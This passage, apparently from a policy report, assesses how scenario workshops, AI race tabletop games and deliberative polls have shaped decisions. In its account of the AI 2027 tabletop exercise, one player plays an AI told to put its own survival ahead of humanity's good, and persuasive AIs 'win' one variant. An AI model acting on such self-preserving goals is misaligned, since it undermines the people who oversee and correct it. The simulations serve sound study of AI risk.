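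Mont Fleur is the method's best-known success, but the main account comes from Kahane, who facilitated the workshops and whose firm now sells the approach. He quotes two independent journalists, but one of them, Waldmeir, credits Keys's briefing, which wasn't part of any scenario. If that briefing mattered most, Mont Fleur's contribution was to bring a minister and his future successor together for an evening.

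### Other explanations for the ANC's change of course

The ANC had other reasons to become cautious. The Soviet Union collapsed while the team was at work, and Slovo could have drawn his lesson from that without the workshops. The government published GEAR four years after the scenarios appeared and a few months after the rand fell sharply. That fall would have pushed most finance ministers in the same direction.

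Many others were also delivering the message. The mining company Anglo American had presented its scenarios, the "High Road" and the "Low Road", to between 25,000 and 30,000 people in the 1980s, and Galer reports that its team leader briefed senior ANC politicians in 1986. Between January 1991 and June 1992, the financial companies Nedcor and Old Mutual presented theirs to more than 45,000 people, including the president and members of the ANC's executive. The economic historian Sampie Terreblanche saw much of this work as an effort by business to protect its position and to warn a future government against heavy social spending. Galer thinks there is "undoubtedly some truth" in this.

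In *Social Contract Scenarios*, the political economist Patrick Bond is especially scathing about the exercises that companies paid for, which he treats as a way for elites to agree a deal without consulting the poor. The insurer Sanlam drew on interviews with 130 prominent people, five of them Africans, for its 1993 exercise. Sanlam reported with approval that the World Bank and several business groups were already working closely with the ANC and pointing out the long-run costs of redistribution. Africa Is Country's *The future of white South Africa* (2014) makes a similar complaint about Mont Fleur, describing it as the best-known of several attempts to persuade ANC policymakers to accept the dominant economic thinking, usually in opulent settings and over wine.

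Kahane and these critics both believe that scenario exercises helped to shift the ANC's position, but they disagree about whether South Africans were better off for it. Their agreement makes it more credible that the exercises had some influence, though critics of business also have a reason to exaggerate how effective its campaigns were. Mont Fleur had one advantage over the corporate roadshows, which was that the ANC's leaders heard its warning about public spending from their own economists rather than from a mining company, where it would sound self-serving.

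In *Making scenario interventions matter*, Cairns and Wright doubt that Mont Fleur did the population much lasting good. They cite South Africa's falling position in an international corruption index and its rank of 105th out of 156 countries in a happiness report. This is weak evidence, since a workshop could have helped prevent an economic crisis in the 1990s without preventing corruption twenty years later. Elsewhere in the article, they credit the project with deep effects on the country.

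The United Nations Development Programme commissioned a history of the project, which Bettye Pruitt edited in 2000. The researchers separated the project's effects on the participants, on the people they talked to and on later policy. They acknowledged that the project could be called "a spectacular success", but noted that South Africans were holding similar dialogues everywhere. They had relied mainly on interviews with participants, so they could say little about what would have happened without the workshops.

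Mont Fleur probably helped a few well-placed economists win an argument, but events were helping them too. Even Kahane's account mostly describes one side learning and changing its mind. The ANC could decide to keep its budget under control whatever its opponents did, whereas a company that pauses its AI work has to worry about whether other companies will pause too.

### Destino Colombia

Kahane used the method again in 1996 and 1997 in Colombia, where the state, left-wing guerrillas and right-wing paramilitaries were at war. The project, Destino Colombia, had a team of about forty, including politicians, business people, trade unionists and peasants. Guerrilla representatives joined by telephone because they were in prison or in hiding.

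This team also wrote four scenarios. In "When the sun rises we'll see", Colombians put off hard decisions and the country slides into chaos. In "A bird in the hand", the government and the guerrillas negotiate a settlement. In "Forward march!", tired voters elect a government that sets out to win the war by force. "In unity lies strength" describes a slower change that starts with ordinary people, as they learn to work together.

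The war got worse. Peace talks that began in 1999 collapsed in 2002, and voters then elected Álvaro Uribe, who pursued the guerrillas much as "Forward march!" had described. The government and the largest guerrilla group, the FARC, signed a peace agreement only in 2016. The president who signed it, Juan Manuel Santos, later praised Destino Colombia as an important event in the search for peace. But Santos had helped to start the project, so his interest in a settlement can't have come from it. Between the project and his presidency, he also served as Uribe's defence minister.

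South Africa had a settlement within two years, while Colombia waited almost twenty. The countries' circumstances explain this difference more easily than the quality of the workshops, since both teams included people from opposite sides and produced stories that outsiders remembered. South Africa's main parties were already negotiating, and members of the Mont Fleur team soon held offices where they could use what they had learned. In Colombia, the armed groups still thought they could gain by fighting. Cairns and Wright note that Kahane found action difficult to bring about in both countries.

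### What researchers found a year or more later

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often the method works. Cairns and Wright cite a comparison by Oteros-Rozas and colleagues of 23 projects, only two of which had evidence of effects more than a year after they finished.

The original paper confirms the count, reporting strong evidence of long-term impact in two of the 23 projects, one in Indonesia and one in Papua New Guinea. The count mainly reflects how rarely researchers looked for such impact, and doesn't show that the other 21 projects failed. Researchers continued monitoring after the project ended in only three of the 23, probably including the two successes, and one team was responsible for all three. Oteros-Rozas and colleagues are also inconsistent about how many projects had a formal evaluation, giving 15 in one passage and implying only three in another. They were reviewing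 their own projects and don't claim that the 23 are representative.

In *Can scenario planning catalyse transformational change?*, Totin, Butler and colleagues followed up on a scenario exercise in Mali. In August 2015, 38 farmers, local officials, journalists and others met for two days in the district of Koutiala to imagine farming there in 2030 under a changing climate. Twelve months later, the researchers interviewed the 26 participants they could still reach.

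| What participants reported after a year | Number of the 26 |
|---|---|
| New or stronger relationships | 24 (92%) |
| Learning from people in other groups | 17 (65%) |
| Changes in their own practice | 16 (62%) |
| A better grasp of how the problems connect | 4 (15%) |

Some of the relationships were useful. A farmer learned from an official about a weather service for mobile phones and now uses it to plan his work. A village chairman and an agricultural adviser settled a land dispute after spending two days in the same room. The changes in practice were mostly small and personal, such as planting trees or recycling household waste. Other organisations in the district were promoting recycling at the same time, and the study had no comparison group. Of the people the researchers reached, 62% had changed their practice, but the share would be 42% if none of the 12 people they missed had changed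 anything.

Totin and colleagues found no effect on policy, although the workshop was part of a programme meant to influence it. They suspect this was because no one from the national government attended. This is the study's most relevant result for anyone hoping to coordinate AI companies. Participants got to know and learn from each other, and many changed what they could change alone, but the decisions that needed someone else's consent did not change.

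*Imagining transformative futures* (Hebinck, Vervoort and colleagues, 2018) compared four food projects, and its results suggest the same conclusion. The facilitators scored each project +1, 0 or −1 on twelve conditions, including institutional support, the mix of participants and workshop design, then added up the scores.

| Project | Who led or backed it | Score | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
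| Burkina Faso, plan for rural areas | The government department revising the plan | 7 | A new plan, with more attention to small farmers |
| Tuscany, food aid | The charity Caritas, with public bodies willing to join | 6 | A round table to coordinate food aid |
| Eindhoven, urban farming | A local network and one left-wing party | 3 | An ambitious vision, then political deadlock |
| Tanzania, national food policy | The researchers | −6 | No discernible change |

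The projects' scores rank in the same order as their results, but the scorers already knew how each project had turned out, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems. The project histories are more informative. Eindhoven had plenty of civil society groups and the boldest vision of the four, but few policymakers or businesses took part. No farmers or charities took part in Burkina Faso, but the department had to write a new plan anyway and used what the workshops produced. Hebinck and colleagues conclude that method mattered less than politics and the people involved. They also warn that organisers who rely on those in power for results may end up with plans that suit those in power. None of the four projects included the poor people it was supposed to help.

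Reinhardt and colleagues returned to four African projects about a year after they ended, including the workshops in Uganda and Tunisia. They put 33 questions only to local researchers, in groups of two to four per project. The answers therefore show how useful the team's own local partners thought the work had been, but not what anyone did with it. The Tunisian project was the most thorough of the four and met all 18 of the study's criteria, but its local team rated it lower than the Ugandan team rated their simpler project. In South Africa, the scenarios weren't ready when the regional authorities were writing their plan. Bad timing also hurt the Tanzanian project, whose workshop clashed with a larger national meeting.

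### When the powerful stay outside

Cairns and Wright argue that a plan may fail even when everyone in the workshop agrees and goes home determined to act, because the result usually depends on more powerful people who weren't there. A national ministry, a multinational company or a lender may find that the plan threatens its interests. It can oppose the plan openly, praise it in public while working against it in private, or do nothing. Participants who represent such an organisation may sincerely agree to the plan, then find that their superiors want something else.

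Cairns and Wright draw on the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg, who followed a Danish town-planning scheme for more than a decade. He found that people with power often decided first and produced their reasons afterwards, and that their version then passed for the rational one. If he is right, a well-argued scenario won't necessarily persuade a powerful opponent, who can commission other experts to produce a different one.

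Participants in a forum can make agreements without the knowledge of the people they represent. Bond recounts how, in South Africa's forums, a trade union representative agreed in 1993 to cut the tariffs that protected the car industry. Most of the car workers learned of it a year later, when the cut took effect in the middle of their first national strike. The representative had the power to agree to the cut without consulting the workers it would hurt. By contrast, an AI company's policy staff might lack the power to commit the company if they agreed to a pause that their chief executive had never heard of.

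Cairns and Wright propose a remedy, Power-Rationality Scenario Analysis, which adds a study of power to the usual steps. The team places everyone who could affect the outcome, or be affected by it, on a grid of power and interest. People with a lot of both are "players". "Subjects" care about the issue but have little power. The most dangerous to overlook are the "context setters", who have power but aren't paying attention yet. For example, an investor in an AI company might ignore a workshop on safety rules until one of the rules threatened to delay a product. For every plan, the team has to ask which context setters it would draw in and whose side they would take.

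Organisers should then invite the most senior people they can get from each group. If someone important won't come, others should play that person's part. Cairns and Wright cite experiments by Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, in which students tried to predict how real conflicts had ended. Those who only thought about each side's position did no better than guessing, while those who acted out the roles reached 90% accuracy. After the workshops, the team also has to check whether anyone has carried out the plan, and go back to an earlier stage if someone has blocked it.

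Much of this is sensible, and the other studies support the diagnosis. Oteros-Rozas and colleagues report that in eight of their 23 projects, powerful groups such as industry, large landowners or decision makers were missing or poorly represented, which damaged the credibility of the work. But Cairns and Wright hadn't tested their proposed remedy, and it is weakest when powerful groups stay away. They admit that powerful people are hard to bring into a process whose other members have very different values. Playing the part of an absent company may help a team predict what the company will do, but it gives the company no reason to act differently. Cairns and Wright's own project in Tasmania had political support and the trust of the agencies involved, but it still had only limited success, which they attribute to the lack of a single champion and of any obvious next step.

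### Opposed camps in AI

People who disagree about AI have already written a text together. *AI 2027* (2025) is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and surpass humans within a few years. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. Later that year, authors from both sides published a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk* listing what they agreed on, for instance that it would be bad if AI improved itself very rapidly in secret, and that governments should watch for this.

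This resembles Kahane's method in that people with incompatible forecasts could agree about a future to avoid. But they agreed as analysts, and none of them decides when a leading company trains or releases a model. To repeat Mont Fleur, organisers would need people like Manuel and Mboweni, whom the leaders of each company already trust and who may one day run it.

The workshops would also need to target a specific decision. The projects in Burkina Faso and South Africa suggest holding them while a government is drafting rules or companies are revising their safety policies, and finishing before the drafts are final. Follow-up would then be fairly cheap. Before the first meeting, the organisers could ask each participant in confidence what their company planned to do if a rival released a more dangerous model. A year later, they could put the same question to the participants and to people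 in similar jobs who hadn't attended, then compare the answers with what the companies had done.

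## Rehearsing an AI race or crisis

At a workshop, organisers can ask an AI company's staff what they would do if a rival released a more dangerous model. In a tabletop exercise, someone playing the rival releases it, and the others have to respond before the turn ends. Players who see a simulated race end badly may work harder to prevent a real one. They may also conclude that rivals always cheat, which would make them harder to coordinate.

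### How a race game works

Intelligence Rising grew out of a three-person role-play that Shahar Avin joined in 2017. The role-play "did not end well", according to the project's page at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. In later versions, the two states are usually the United States and China, and each turn covers two years. The teams negotiate before they choose their moves. Each team has a budget and scores for "hard", "soft" and "cyber" power, which affect its chances of getting what it wants.

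A team can make a move in public or tell only the facilitator. In an example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the players running Microsoft sign a treaty to hold back their most advanced research until the safety work is finished, then secretly continue the research.

Players can try almost anything, so the facilitator has to decide on the spot what would happen, and rolls dice when the result is uncertain. If the American team tries to nationalise a company, it may have to pass an extra test that represents opposition in Congress. If the teams sign a treaty, the facilitator may privately ask each one whether it will comply or cheat. The facilitator also tells them how easy cheating would be, which depends on how much effort the teams put into verification.

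At the end, each team that deploys the most advanced AI in the game rolls to find out whether its system is safe, and a single unsafe system causes a bad ending. Suppose every system has an 80% chance of being safe. If one team deploys, the chance of a good ending is 80%, but if three do, it is 0.8³, or about 51%. The teams would therefore do better to build one system together, even if each trusts its own engineers.

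In the discussion afterwards, players can reveal and explain their secret moves. A team that came under attack may learn only then what the attacker feared.

### What the facilitators saw

Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly describe how often things happened in words, without counting games.

| What happened | How often, according to the facilitators |
|---|---|
| Technology companies raced when all research was public | Almost always |
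| Governments raced through companies they backed | Most games |
| Governments competed directly | A large minority of games |
| The team in second place attacked the leader | Quite a few games |
| Teams agreed to slow down or to build the most advanced AI jointly | A few games |
| Someone broke such an agreement | Usually |
| A team about to deploy held back because of an imminent safety concern | Never |

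The last row is the most striking because many of the players already worried about AI safety, and the facilitators explicitly offered them the choice to wait in almost every game. Players running companies spent a lot of time warning governments about safety, then cut corners on safety themselves as the end approached. Governments that started negotiating late usually failed to find terms both could accept. When they did sign a hurried agreement, someone often broke it, and the game ended in cyberattacks or fighting.

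Games went better when players recognised the danger early, built up trust over several simulated years and signed agreements they could verify. Military conflict never improved the outcome. Pausing development before the most advanced level also tended to help, because it left time to check that the systems were safe, though the facilitators concede that a pause may be less realistic. In almost every game at least one team pushed for safety, which often helped but did not guarantee a good outcome.

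It is hard to know how much of this would carry over to real companies and governments. The facilitators decided how hard it was to cheat on a treaty, so verified treaties may have worked partly because the facilitators believe in verification. The designers also gave each team its own conditions for winning, included some outcomes in which everyone loses, and built the game so that companies would race unless governments stepped in. Frequent races are therefore unsurprising. The teams' refusal to delay at the end is more informative, since nothing in the rules forced it. But players who gamble with humanity lose nothing if the dice go against them, and after four hours they may just want to see what happens.

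Of the 35 games with a physical location, 34 took place in Europe or the United States and one in Singapore. The facilitators noticed that players, who were mostly American or European, found it easier to portray Western leaders. These players tended to portray the Chinese government as more careful about safety than the technology companies. The facilitators say they have become more willing to accept China "winning" a race, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. The games are evidence of how Western players imagine China, but Chinese officials might play quite differently.

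The facilitators also think that the game can greatly change what players believe about AI, and that acting as a rival helps people understand the rival's constraints, though they call these impressions. In an earlier version of the paper, Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention a forthcoming evaluation by Mani and others that was to use surveys and interviews with participants. To find out whether the game affected a company's decisions, researchers would also have to study what the players did after returning to work.

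### A pause that worked and one that failed

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has its own exercise. The version that Montréal's AI safety, ethics, and governance community advertised as *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* begins in January 2028, when a leading American company has an AI that codes as well as its best engineers. Participants play the US government, the company's leaders, its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs. A facilitator called "Reality" plays everyone else. Each turn lasts about half an hour and covers one to three months, so players have much less simulated time to build trust than in Intelligence Rising.

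In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI in a room of about a dozen people. A dice roll determined his character's values, and he had to put the AI's own survival ahead of doing right by humanity whenever the two conflicted. With a luckier roll, the people playing presidents and executives could have made the same decisions and had a much better chance of a good ending.

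The exercise cannot independently confirm the *AI 2027* scenario. According to the summary Manuel reposted on a discussion forum, *AI 2027* drew partly on wargames, and in the game Adler joined, AI improved at the pace the scenario forecasts.

One player has described two variants. In "Plan A", the American president was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the organisers expect a real one to be, and led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible. The humans won easily. The AIs won easily in "Optimal China", where the Chinese government was the worried and competent one and the other players behaved as the organisers thought their real counterparts would.

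The player attributes this to the two governments' unequal bargaining power. The United States had more computing power and was likely to win the race, so China was willing to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. When China proposed the pause, it had nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and didn't fear losing control of AI. It couldn't even win over economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose the United States. Better communication would not have solved this, because the American side preferred racing to a joint pause and so was not in a stag hunt.

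Each variant was played once, and other factors could have changed the result. The AI's goals were drawn at random. An organiser thought the Chinese players could have been bolder, and they had little time, since the game began about nine months before superintelligence. The AIs were also highly persuasive, and past a certain point everyone important had to have an AI adviser. The player wasn't sure real AIs would be that persuasive.

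Even so, the comparison is useful to anyone proposing a pause led by China, because they would have to explain what China could offer a stronger rival. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends testing a proposal by trying to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better, and noting where that is hard to do. A proposal can fail this test even if the scenario is a poor forecast.

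### Everyone on the same side

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are about artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In a 2025 post, Girven, a member of the RAND team, counted 52 runs over the previous year, which used nine scenarios and took more than 1,400 player hours. Each run lasts two hours, so the average was about 13 players a run. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total number of runs in the hundreds.

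Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran the scenario in *Infinite Potential* four times. The players acted as the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, and the story they received included foreign governments' moves. An exercise in which all the players act for one government can show how that government might reach a decision, but not whether two governments would reach a deal.

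Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first learn from American intelligence that China will spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then an American company announces that it has passed a threshold it regards as AGI, and asks the government for help. Participants wanted the government to be able to check such claims itself, but they disagreed about what to do next. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage recommended more aggressive action, even if it bypassed the government's usual procedures. Those who emphasised the safety risks were prepared to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

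*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten later exercises in which 119 officials, analysts and other experts responded to a pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. Their top priority was better surveillance and early warning of outbreaks, but they were divided over whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. As in the earlier scenario, players agreed more readily that the government needed more information than on whom to restrain.

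RAND's European branch worked with the British government's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, on three exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 officials acted as cabinet members while criminals used a fictional AI model for cyberattacks (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). In the scenario, their government had funded and publicly backed the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake. They also had to rely on the company's assessment of how dangerous its model was.

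The officials got stuck early on whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. Nobody had set a threshold beforehand, so they spent time debating the question instead of responding to the attacks. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model with few safeguards, this time with open weights that anyone could download. The government's influence over the first developer no longer helped much, and negotiations with other countries moved too slowly.

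Participants wanted thresholds agreed in advance, government experts who could test models, and international arrangements that could take effect quickly. The first two suit an exercise like RAND's because a government could do them alone, so officials could take the ideas back to their ministries without waiting for a rival to agree. The third requires other governments, which would have to take part in the exercise or join separate negotiations.

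### Exercises that prepare a specific action

Some organisers want results they can use within months. In June 2024, the American Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) brought together more than 50 experts from government, AI developers such as OpenAI, and companies such as Nvidia and Amazon Web Services. They spent four hours at Microsoft's offices in Virginia rehearsing a cyberattack on an AI system. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, the agency learned whom to contact at the companies in an emergency, and the companies learned whom to contact in government.

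CISA also planned to use the lessons in a playbook for AI security incidents, due by the end of the year. It published one in January 2025, which explains how companies can voluntarily share information about such incidents. This coordination is modest, because a company gives up almost nothing by naming a contact and gains if others do the same. It has more to lose by reporting that it has been hacked, so a real attack is a much harder test of the arrangement.

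The US Army went further because it used its exercises to look for things to buy. The Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) reports that an exercise with about 15 chief executives in September 2025 launched Project ARIA, a programme to use AI in planning, budgeting and supply. On 27 April 2026, the Army invited 14 senior executives to the Pentagon for a half-day exercise on cyber defence. AWS, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part. In the scenario, set during a crisis in the Pacific, an enemy used AI to launch attacks that changed faster than human defenders could respond.

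The event was closer to a seminar than a game. Each executive suggested ways to handle the attacks and took questions from officers and officials, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. The Army had already set aside money to quickly buy some of the tools the executives suggested and test them with two cyber defence units.

In August, the Army asked companies to propose AI agents that could defend its networks, under a pilot called Project Griffin. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the exercises and the pilot belong to the same programme. The Army wanted a complete record of everything the agents did, a way to undo their commands and a "master kill switch". It received more than 100 proposals. *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper,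 2026) reports that in October the Army chose AWS and World Wide Technology for work worth $2.6 million in total. That was six months after the exercise. The Army had hoped to start testing tools within 30 to 90 days, and may have tested others sooner.

The exercise also raised the policy question of how much risk to accept from AI agents, and whether to give them more freedom in wartime. This was the biggest of the 19 points that Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, wrote down, none of which was a product. Ceder (2026) reports in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* that by October, a board in his command was deciding which tasks each agent could do unsupervised, though humans still oversaw all of the agents' work.

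The Army might have done much of this anyway. It was already using AI to detect intrusions, and an official described a real attack by an OpenAI model on the AI company Hugging Face as a "reality check". But the sequence from discussion to purchase is clearer than anything that followed the other exercises, probably because one organisation could make the decision and had the money ready, and the companies it invited had products to sell. None of them had to give anything up in the hope that a competitor would do the same.

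### Does rehearsing a race make one more likely?

A race scenario could help bring about the race it describes. In the earlier example of six AI companies, a company that gives each rival a 95% chance of pausing sees about a 77% chance that all five will, just above the 75% it needs. If its executives then play a game in which someone always cheats, they might lower their estimate for each rival to 90%. The chance that all five pause would fall to about 59%, and the company would race. If executives at the other companies play the same game and draw the same conclusion, their companies will race too, confirming the doubts they had about each other.

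Some indirect evidence supports this worry. In Two Moonshots, players who believed that the first to reach AGI would gain an advantage advised more aggressive action, so an exercise that spreads this belief could make governments more aggressive. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, whose games left them more afraid of military conflict, recommend that governments prepare options for nationalising AI companies. The Army's exercise, built around an enemy that uses AI faster than humans can react, led officers to consider giving their own AI more autonomy. An adversary who heard about that might well do the same. However, officials were already seeing real attackers use AI, so they had reason to consider more autonomy even without an exercise.

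People who run or promote these exercises believe that the games also teach cooperation. *Rehearsing the Future*, an essay in favour of them, argues that people discover their blind spots by playing both adversaries and allies. This is an argument rather than a finding, but some of the facilitators' observations support it. They saw players take up the cause of safety halfway through a game and learn that good intentions were not enough. The facilitators' own fear of war has led them to put more weight on agreements between states.

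A game that lowers executives' trust in rival companies might also convince them that a race would be much worse than they had thought. They would then need less trust to pause. The game could therefore make a pause more or less likely, depending on which belief it changes more.

Organisers could measure this by randomly assigning groups to two versions of a scenario, one of which offers a workable inspection scheme from the first turn. They would ask each player privately, before the game, right after it and some months later, how bad a race would be and how likely a rival is to keep an agreement. If RAND ran games at its first-year rate, it would complete 26 of each version within twelve months, with more than 300 players per version.

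## How deliberative polls change opinions about AI

Most players in AI tabletop exercises are officials, executives or people who already work on AI. Everyone else usually enters the debate through opinion polls. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls from 2026 in which 55% to 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each poll used different wording, and people can answer such questions in seconds without having thought about them before.

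James Fishkin, who directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, uses deliberative polls to try to find out what people would think if they had time to learn about an issue and discuss it. In theory, a company or government can rely more on these opinions because the people who hold them have already heard the opposing arguments.

### From the first survey to the second

Meta held a forum with Fishkin's lab in October 2023 about how AI chatbots should treat their users. Recruitment differed slightly from Fishkin's method, which starts with a random sample. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that the polling firm YouGov drew on panels that people had chosen to join, and gave a first survey to about 16,300 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. About a third were interested in taking part. The organisers invited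 3,974 of them and kept another 1,502 as a control group. The forum had 1,545 participants.

Participants received a briefing, checked by an outside advisory committee, with arguments for and against each of 38 proposals. Democracy Technologies, an outlet that sent an observer, reports that the briefing was 50 pages long. Participants then met by video in groups of about ten for two sessions of roughly three hours each. Software ran the discussions without a human moderator. It limited each turn to 45 seconds, prompted people who hadn't spoken and moved the group on to the next proposal. Many speakers didn't realise they could end their turn early, so groups spent a lot of time in silence. Some participants left their cameras off and said nothing while the observer was there.

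Near the end of each discussion, the groups wrote questions for a panel of six experts and voted on which to ask. Afterwards, the participants took a second survey, as did 1,108 people in the control group.

### What a change can show

In November 2025, Meta and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab asked 319 Americans about glasses with built-in AI. One proposal was for the glasses to process their surroundings constantly and decide for themselves when to record. Opposition to this rose from 55% before the discussion to 73% after it, but support fell only from 18% to 16% (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). Unless many people switched sides in both directions, most of the new opponents must have previously answered "don't know" or placed themselves in the middle. The discussion seems to have helped undecided people make up their minds more than it won over supporters.

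Opinion can also appear to shift when fewer people answer "don't know." Support for letting governments decide how people use the glasses in public rose from 32% to 39%, but the proposal's average rating rose only from 4.05 to 4.25, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

Participants learned some things much better than others. The share who could correctly describe "frontier AI" rose from 51% to 79%, and the share who knew what an AI hallucination is rose from 38% to 55%. Only 47% could say how AI models learn, up from 40%, and 13% knew what kind of data language models use, hardly more than before.

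Even with a control group, researchers can't tell which part of an event changed people's minds, since the briefing, the experts and the other participants could all have contributed. Uneven participation also weakens the comparison for the 2023 forum. Everyone in both groups had said they were interested, but only 39% of those invited took part, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey. People willing to give up part of a weekend may have been more open to changing their minds than people who only had to fill in another survey.

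Small changes in opinion deserve little weight. The organisers could make 152 comparisons (38 proposals in four countries), and about eight would look statistically significant at the usual 5% level even if nobody's opinion had changed. The lab points out that an unchanged opinion is also a result, since people kept it after hearing the case against it.

### What moved in Meta's forums

The table shows the percentage of 2023 forum participants who agreed, before and after deliberating. The figures are not adjusted for changes in the control groups.

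| Statement | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should use past conversations even if the user isn't told | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
| They should do so if the user is told | 78 → 78 | 77 → 74 | 73 → 84 | 67 → 75 |
| They should do so if the user is told and can see and delete the history | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 |
| AI has a positive impact | 78 → 82 | 56 → 61 | 66 → 75 | 50 → 54 |

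Average ratings of the first proposal fell in all four countries by far more than chance would explain. Deliberation also changed Americans' favorite answer to the question of how often a chatbot should tell users that it is a bot. Beforehand, the most popular answer was every time it responds, with 34%. Afterwards, only 19% wanted that, and 39% preferred to be told once, when they register. A company that relied on the first survey might have built a chatbot that users soon found annoying.

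The next forum, in October 2024, had nearly 900 participants from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey and a control group of 1,033, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). Participants considered 19 proposals about AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks for their users. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the lab's parent centre, Stanford CDDRL, reports that they wanted to actively choose whether an agent remembered their behaviour, and wanted it to be open about the tasks it completed. The share with a positive view of AI's impact rose by one percentage point in South Africa and by 8 to 12 points in the other four countries.

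The lab's report on the glasses forum compares participants with the control group only before the event. The two groups were similar then, but that doesn't show how much opinions would have changed without the discussions.

### What Meta did with the results

Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, last updated in March 2026, says the forum guided features that tell users what the AI is doing, such as notifications, and informed the company's approach to chatbot memory. It also credits the forum with helping a team decide that AI agents should have a more neutral default style.

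This is Meta's own account, and it includes no dates or internal documents that would let an outsider check it. Meta also reports an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use past conversations if users know about it. But between 67% and 78% of participants already thought so before they deliberated, so Meta would have learned much the same from an ordinary survey. Meta also had a commercial reason to like this answer, because a chatbot that remembers its users can be a more personal product.

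The most specific change came from an earlier forum on bullying in virtual worlds. Meta says the forum "played a direct role" in the decision to offer creators mute assist, a tool that uses automatic speech detection in public spaces.

There is less to report about the later forums. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, which announced the 2024 results, lists several improvements, including that Meta would disclose more about how it used the results and that the lab would call past participants to tell them what had happened. Yet Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated 17 months after the event, describes the findings but names no product that changed because of them. Meta added the glasses forum to its list in June 2026, again without naming a change.

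### The forum that six companies shared

In November 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held its first Industry-Wide Forum, in which Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal all listened to the same 503 participants from the United States and India. The participants discussed how people should use AI agents and where agents would be most valuable. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to risky uses if there were safeguards, such as having the user approve an action before the agent completes it. They also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms instead of guessing. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that they wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

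These two summaries report which way opinion moved, but not how far or how it compared with a control group. They also don't mention any changes companies made as a result. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the findings underscored the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, which were already priorities for the company.

Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, announced a second forum for 2026 with more companies and a broader agenda. By early December 2026, the lab did not appear to have published results from it.

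### Two polls about laws

Governments can use the same method to test a law. In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab asked 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado about proposals in Colorado's law on AI systems that help make decisions about people in areas such as jobs, healthcare and housing. The control groups had 273 and 67 people, according to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*.

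The Colorado groups were large enough to detect only large effects. If opinion was evenly split, support among the 52 participants and the 67 controls would have to differ by about 18 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. For the national groups, the difference would have to be about nine points. Comparing each person's first and second answers would detect smaller effects, but 52 people are still very few to represent a state.

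The lab's page on the poll doesn't mention any decision that followed from it. Colorado did reconsider the law, which, according to GovTech, legislators had already delayed until 30 June 2026. At about the time of the poll, the governor brought together business, education and consumer-rights advocates to end a long dispute over the law. TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* reports that they agreed on a replacement five months later. The governor needed their agreement because they could have kept blocking a new law, which the poll's participants had no power to do.

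Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* also includes a poll in Taiwan on using AI to protect the integrity of information. Taiwan's digital ministry held it in March 2024 with about 450 people, recruited by texting 200,000 random phone numbers. That July, the legislature passed a law against online fraud that makes large platforms verify their advertisers. Audrey Tang, digital minister at the time of the poll, credits the participants with shaping the law. The timing fits, but the government was already trying to stop fraudulent advertisements. As with Hawai'i's climate law, showing what the participants added would require drafts from before and after the event.

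### How long the changes last

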